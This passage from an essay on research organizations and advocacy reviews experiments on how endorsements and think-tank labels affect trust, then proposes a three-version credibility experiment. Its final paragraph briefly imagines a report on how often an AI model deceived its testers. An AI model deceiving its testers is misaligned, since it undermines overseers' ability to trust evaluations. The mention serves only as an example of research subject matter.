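Supporting a candidate seems to be much riskier than supporting a policy. In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning about the endorsement affected trust in the journal. In July and August 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 American adults read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

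The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a unit that makes different survey questions comparable.

| Change after reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

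Only the first of the effects on Biden supporters was statistically significant. The journal therefore lost a great deal of trust on one side and gained very little on the other. The endorsement also barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

People can exaggerate their distrust in a survey, so Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s articles, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had.

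Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had made one. This suggests that people were learning something new about the journal, and weren't just annoyed by a reminder of politics. It also suggests that an organization with a reputation for neutrality has more to lose from a political act than one that people already consider political. Epoch AI would probably surprise its readers more by backing a bill than a campaign group would.

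Zhang cautions that the experiment measured reactions only once, so the effect may have faded quickly, and that few organizations are as famous as *Nature*. He sees his results as compatible with Kotcher's, because urging people to vote for someone is a stronger form of advocacy than recommending a policy. A US research charity can't endorse candidates, so the risk comes more from related groups, such as a sister organization that takes part in elections or a campaign like Public First Action. If readers connect those groups with the researchers, the groups' endorsements could reduce trust in the charity.

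### The same study with a different author

Both experiments measured what the public thinks, but lobbyists and policy researchers mostly write for officials. UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) describes an experiment on officials by Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia. Public servants in British Columbia read several policy studies and rated their credibility. For half of the participants, Doberstein switched the authors' affiliations.

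The labels had large effects. Science 2.0's *Are think tanks more credible to government employees?* reports that officials found a study by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, far more credible when they believed an academic had written it. Officials rated a university economist's study very highly under its real label, but its rating "plummeted dramatically" when they believed it came from another think tank, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. Research-based advocacy groups faced a similar penalty. Doberstein later repeated and extended the experiment in *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017).

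The officials may have had good reasons to consider the label. A university label suggests that the work was peer reviewed and that the researcher's job doesn't depend on the conclusion, which is useful to someone who can't check the analysis. But the officials were all reading the same text, so at least some of them must have misjudged it under one label or the other. Doberstein warns in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* that reports from think tanks and advocacy groups "may hit a brick wall in government" even when newspapers cover them.

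For the battery institute, this is the best evidence that looking like a campaign group carries a penalty, but it doesn't show that giving up lobbying would remove it. The penalty applied to think tanks as well as advocacy groups, and an institute that stopped lobbying would still be a think tank. The two think tanks in these examples also have well-known political leanings, the Fraser Institute to the right and the Canadian Centre to the left. An official may have been reacting to those leanings, to the lack of peer review, or to the idea of a think tank in general.

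### A test with three labels

None of these experiments tested whether readers notice that a legally separate organization does a research group's lobbying, or whether they give the group any credit for the separation, and none involved AI researchers. An institute might reasonably want to know whether readers care before it sets up a sister organization.

Doberstein's design would need only a small change. Legislative staff and members of the public would read the battery institute's fire report, with one of three descriptions on the first page:

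| Version | Description on the first page |
|---|---|
| Lobbies itself | The institute studies battery safety and lobbies for a ban on indoor batteries. |
| Separate organization | The institute studies battery safety. A legally separate sister organization lobbies for a ban on indoor batteries. |
| No lobbying | The institute studies battery safety. It does not lobby, and neither does any related organization. |

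Each reader would see only one version, because comparing descriptions side by side would make the lobbying more obvious than it normally is. Readers would rate the report's credibility, give their own estimate of the fire risk, and decide whether to cite the report in a memo to a senator. They would be asked only at the end who they thought was lobbying for the ban, because asking earlier would draw their attention to the lobbying.

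If readers rated the report with the separate organization as highly as the one with no lobbying, and higher than the one from the institute that lobbies itself, they would be giving credit for the separation. If they rated it no higher than the report from the institute that lobbies itself, they would be treating the two organizations as one. Equal ratings for all three versions could mean that readers don't mind lobbying or that they didn't notice it, and the last question would help show which.

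The number of readers needed depends on the size of the effect. For the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number for each version is roughly:

15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 390 people per version, or roughly 1,200 in total, close to the size of Kotcher's sample. Recruiting that many is feasible with the public but not with legislative staff. With 60 staff members per version, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 0.5. That is enough to detect a loss of trust as large as *Nature*'s among Trump supporters, but probably not one as small as the loss for US scientists in general.

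Half of the readers should get a version of the report with a serious flaw, such as a total that includes units that smoked and shut themselves off, with the definition in a footnote. A good label should help readers tell sound research from weak. If "does not lobby" raised trust in both versions equally, it would help the institute more than the senator.

In an AI version of the experiment, the report could describe how often a model deceived its testers, and the bill could require outside audits. The researchers could also add a description in which the same person runs the research group and its lobbying arm, as at the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund in 2024. If readers trusted that pair as much as two organizations with different leaders, they would be giving credit just for being legally separate. *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall and colleagues' follow-up to Kotcher's study,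 included both controversial and uncontroversial proposals. The AI experiment should too, because readers who dislike the bill may object to the lobbying more than readers who support it.
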